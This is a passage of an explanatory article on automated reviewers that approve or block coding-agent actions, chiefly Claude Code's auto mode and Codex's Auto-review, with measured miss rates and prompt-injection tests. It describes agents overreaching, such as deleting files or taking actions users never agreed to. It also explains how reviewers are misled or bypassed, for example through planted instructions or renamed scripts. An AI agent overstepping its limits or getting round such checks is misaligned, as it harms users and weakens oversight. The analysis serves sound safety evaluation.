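No company could require two people and a phone call for every action an agent takes, though that much effort is reasonable for a change of bank account. An automated reviewer is a model or rule set that judges an action before a person does or in place of one, and it could handle most routine requests. The two best-documented examples, auto mode in Anthropic's Claude Code and Auto-review in OpenAI's Codex, review the actions of coding agents.

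### How auto mode decides

Anthropic's *Permission modes* describes a fixed order of checks. With a few exceptions, the first one that applies decides what happens:

1. Software applies the user's standing rules. "Never" rules block the action, "ask" rules send it to the person and "allow" rules let it run. Auto mode ignores the broadest "allow" rules, such as permission to run any Python program.
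2. Software allows actions that only read, and edits to files in the project folder. Some files are protected, including Claude Code's own settings.
3. Nearly everything else goes to the reviewer, a second model that allows or blocks the action.

When Claude Code sends an action to the reviewer, it includes the user's messages, the project's written instructions and the agent's earlier tool calls, apart from simple lookups. It leaves out the agent's explanations, which might sway the reviewer toward a bad decision, and the results of tool calls, which might contain planted instructions. But if a user says "cancel my job" and the agent tries to cancel job abc123, the reviewer can't check whether the agent looked up that ID or made it up, because it doesn't see tool results.

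The version Anthropic described in March 2026 worked in two stages. A quick yes-or-no check blocked anything doubtful, and a slower check then reconsidered the blocked actions. The second stage cut false stops from 8.5% to 0.4% of harmless actions but raised the miss rate from 6.6% to 17% on real cases in which Claude had gone too far. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewer had identified the danger but wrongly treated it as something the user had agreed to.

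A user can lift many of the blocks, but only by describing the exact action, according to Anthropic's *Configure auto mode*. "Force-push this branch" authorises overwriting a project's shared history, but "clean up the repo" doesn't. No request can lift the block on sending private data outside, and the reviewer can't approve an action that matches a specific "ask" rule. Commands to delete something like the user's whole home folder normally bypass the reviewer too, and in a terminal the user has two minutes to approve such a command before software refuses it.

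A condition typed into the chat, such as "don't push until I review", also counts as a reason to block. But compaction can remove the condition, as seems to have happened with Yue's inbox. Anthropic therefore recommends a standing rule for any condition that must be guaranteed.

When the reviewer blocks an action, Claude receives a reason and can try a safer approach or ask the user. If the reviewer blocks three actions in a row or twenty in a session, auto mode pauses and Claude Code asks the user instead. Auto mode resumes as soon as the user approves an action. If nobody is there to ask, the blocked action doesn't run, but Claude keeps working.

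### From preview to default

Auto mode first appeared as a research preview in late March 2026, according to Anthropic's *Week 13 · March 23–27, 2026* (2026). Hall's *PSA* (2026) reports that it became the default for new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans on 14 August. Enterprise customers still had to turn it on then.

By late November, auto mode was the default for interactive terminal and VS Code sessions in recent versions of Claude Code, on every plan. People who have chosen another default keep it, and administrators can turn auto mode off. Organisations that use Anthropic's settings for HIPAA, the US health privacy law, still start with manual approval.

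### Auto-review in Codex

Codex normally works in a sandbox. In April 2026, OpenAI released Auto-review, which uses a separate Codex agent to approve or deny each request to act outside it. The snapshot from Trębacz and colleagues includes seven denials. Codex found another way forward after four of them and stopped to ask the user after the other three.

The Codex reviewer gets more information than Anthropic's does. OpenAI lets it read the agent's visible messages and the results of tool calls, and it can run read-only checks. It could therefore find out where a job number came from, but it can also read a misleading explanation or a planted instruction. Anthropic tried giving its reviewer the same kinds of material and got worse results on its test of overeager actions.

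After a denial, Codex instructs the agent not to pursue the same result through a workaround. It interrupts the agent's turn after three denials in a row, or ten in the last 50 reviews. The user can approve a denied action for one retry, but the reviewer checks it again and may deny it again.

By OpenAI's own count, Auto-review caught 90.3% of the synthetic cases in which an agent went too far. OpenAI also reports that its testers misled the reviewer into approving commands. The reviewer checks only requests to leave the sandbox, so it can't catch harm that an agent does inside it.

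### Harm in real sessions

The evidence closest to everyday work is Anthropic's comparison of flagged Claude Code sessions from May and June 2026. Of these, 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the auto-mode sessions contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for. Auto mode also did better at every other severity level Anthropic tested.

These are shares of flagged sessions, so they don't measure how common harm was overall. Suppose people ran 10,000 sessions in each mode, and the software flagged 100 manual sessions and 300 auto-mode sessions. The published percentages would then mean about six harmful manual sessions and seven harmful auto-mode sessions, so auto mode would be slightly worse. Anthropic doesn't report how many sessions it flagged in either mode.

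Users also chose their own mode. Developers working on production systems may have preferred to approve actions by hand, and they had more opportunity to cause serious harm. The bias could also favor manual approval, if people used auto mode for longer tasks where more could go wrong. Some harm in the manual sessions may have come from standing rules that let a command run without anyone seeing it. The comparison is encouraging for auto mode, but it can't show that switching modes would halve a given user's risk.

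### Outside tests

In adversarial tests by Apollo Research, an AI safety company, auto mode's miss rate was 12% at first and 7% after Anthropic strengthened it.

Anthropic also commissioned Trajectory Labs to test resistance to prompt injection. None of 720 attempts succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. But Anthropic's latest models resisted nearly every attempt even without a reviewer (0.09% succeeded), so the test is weak evidence of how much auto mode adds. Auto-review made a clearer difference in Codex, where it cut the success rate from 19.03% to 5.83%. OpenAI has since updated auto-review.

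Auto mode did worse in independent tests. *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents* (2026) cites outside testing in which it missed as many as 81% of the actions it should have stopped. Some actions, such as edits to project files, are outside the reviewer's scope, and these made up 36.8% of the actions in the test. The testers deliberately used requests that left the agent's limits unclear, so 81% isn't a fair estimate for ordinary work, and Anthropic has since added more blocking rules. Still, the result fits Anthropic's own finding that the reviewer often misjudges what the user agreed to. Spelling out what the agent may do could help, as the title of *Explicit authorization scope improves LLM-based permission checking in coding agents* (2026) suggests.

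Another benchmark, *Ajar* (2026), tested auto mode inside Claude Code because Anthropic hasn't released its source code. The researchers used hidden instructions to make the agent propose particular actions, then recorded whether auto mode allowed them. When they put the same instructions in the user's message, auto mode allowed every action. That makes sense for a reviewer that treats a specific request as consent, but it also means auto mode may not protect users from their own mistakes. Claude didn't propose some of the actions, so auto mode's score covers fewer actions than the other systems' scores do.

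An automated reviewer is easiest to justify for people who would otherwise have no approval step. In July 2026, OpenAI's Thibault Sottiaux explained a handful of cases in which GPT-5.6 had unexpectedly deleted files (quoted in Willison, 2026). He said most happened when users had given Codex full access without the sandbox or Auto-review. He didn't say how many people use those settings, so the cases can't show how much Auto-review would have helped.

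### What screening leaves for the person

An automated reviewer can also screen actions and pass the suspicious ones to a person. Suppose an agent takes 1,000 actions, two of them dangerous. The screen flags 89% of the dangerous actions, the rate Anthropic measured in its experiment with paid testers, and an illustrative 1% of the harmless ones.

- Dangerous actions flagged: 2 × 0.89 = 1.78
- Harmless actions flagged: 998 × 0.01 ≈ 9.98
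- Dangerous share of flagged actions: 1.78 / 11.76 ≈ 15%

About 12 actions reach the person, and roughly 15% of them are dangerous, instead of 0.2%. With the false-stop rate of 0.4% that Anthropic measured, about six actions would reach the person, and 31% of them would be dangerous.

At two minutes per request, 12 requests take 24 minutes, while 1,000 would take more than 33 hours. The person could afford to spend much longer on each one. But a shorter queue doesn't prevent harm unless the person also makes better decisions:

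| Arrangement | Requests to the person | Dangerous actions that run, on average |
|---|---|---|
| The person reviews everything and catches 13.6% | 1,000 | 1.73 |
| The person reviews flagged actions and still catches 13.6% | 12 | 1.76 |
| The person reviews flagged actions and catches half | 12 | 1.11 |
| The screen blocks flagged actions without asking | 0 | 0.22 |

If the person is no more careful than before, screening makes things very slightly worse, because the person never sees the dangerous actions that the screen misses. Screening starts to prevent more harm once the person catches about 15% of the flagged dangers. A person with so few requests to review should be able to do that, though people in Yan's experiment still approved 46% of the overreach that a model had sent them. The person may also get used to false alarms, since about 85% of the flagged actions are harmless.

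Blocking flagged actions outright prevents the most harm in this example but also stops about ten harmless actions. Auto mode works more like this than like a system that sends every flagged action to a person for approval. Its mistaken blocks are less disruptive than they might be, because Claude can often finish the task another way.

The requests that still reach the person are harder than before. The person has to decide whether an unusual action is what they wanted, rather than approve a long run of routine commands. Someone returning after the agent has worked alone for three hours may need to read back through the session before deciding.

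### Objections to automated review

The reviewer and the agent may share blind spots. By default, auto mode uses Claude Sonnet 5 to check actions proposed by Claude, and OpenAI uses one of its own models to check Codex. If both models misunderstand a command in the same way, the second check adds little. Vaughan (2026) cites data suggesting that AI products make fewer comments on code from the same product than on code from a rival. This evidence is indirect, because reviewing code is a different job from approving actions, and fewer comments don't necessarily mean more missed errors.

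The reviewer has a narrower job than the agent, which is under pressure to finish the task. In Claude Code, the reviewer also works from different information. A person isn't always a better second check. In Anthropic's tester experiment, people refused only six dangerous commands that the automated reviewer allowed. But those commands were clearly dangerous, whereas most of the real misses Anthropic examined depended on what the user had agreed to. Users have an advantage in judging those cases because they know what they meant.

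Most of the favourable evidence comes from companies that sell these products. Apollo Research and Trajectory Labs are outside organisations, but Anthropic arranged their tests and published the results. Anthropic could reply that it didn't make the tests easy for itself, since Apollo used attacks it had never seen and Trajectory Labs also withheld its scenarios from the company. Anthropic also published the 17% miss rate, which reflects poorly on its product. OpenAI has gone further in one respect by releasing Auto-review's code and policy, so outsiders can examine how it works. None of this replaces independent tests on ordinary work, and little evidence of that kind has been published so far.

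A model can't be held to account either. It can't lose its job, pay compensation or explain itself to a court, and its approval wouldn't meet a legal requirement for a human decision. Supporters can reply that the company remains responsible, and that someone can answer for the reviewer's settings as a manager answers for a spending policy. That works only if someone chose the settings. A developer whose new sessions started in auto mode by default may never have considered which risks to accept.

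### Where a person should still approve

Anthropic advises people to review Claude's actions themselves, rather than rely on auto mode, when the actions involve high-stakes changes to production systems. Auto mode blocks production deployments by default, but a specific enough request from the user can lift that block. A company that wants a separate approval for each deployment therefore needs an "ask" rule.

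The payments agent could use the same arrangement. An automated reviewer could check address corrections and small payments to known suppliers, while the rules for bank accounts and the production database stayed as strict as before. These rules have to cover every way of carrying out the actions they restrict. In Claude Code, a rule about a command matches the command as written, so a script that makes the same change under another name could get past it. Restricting the agent's database access would prevent this.
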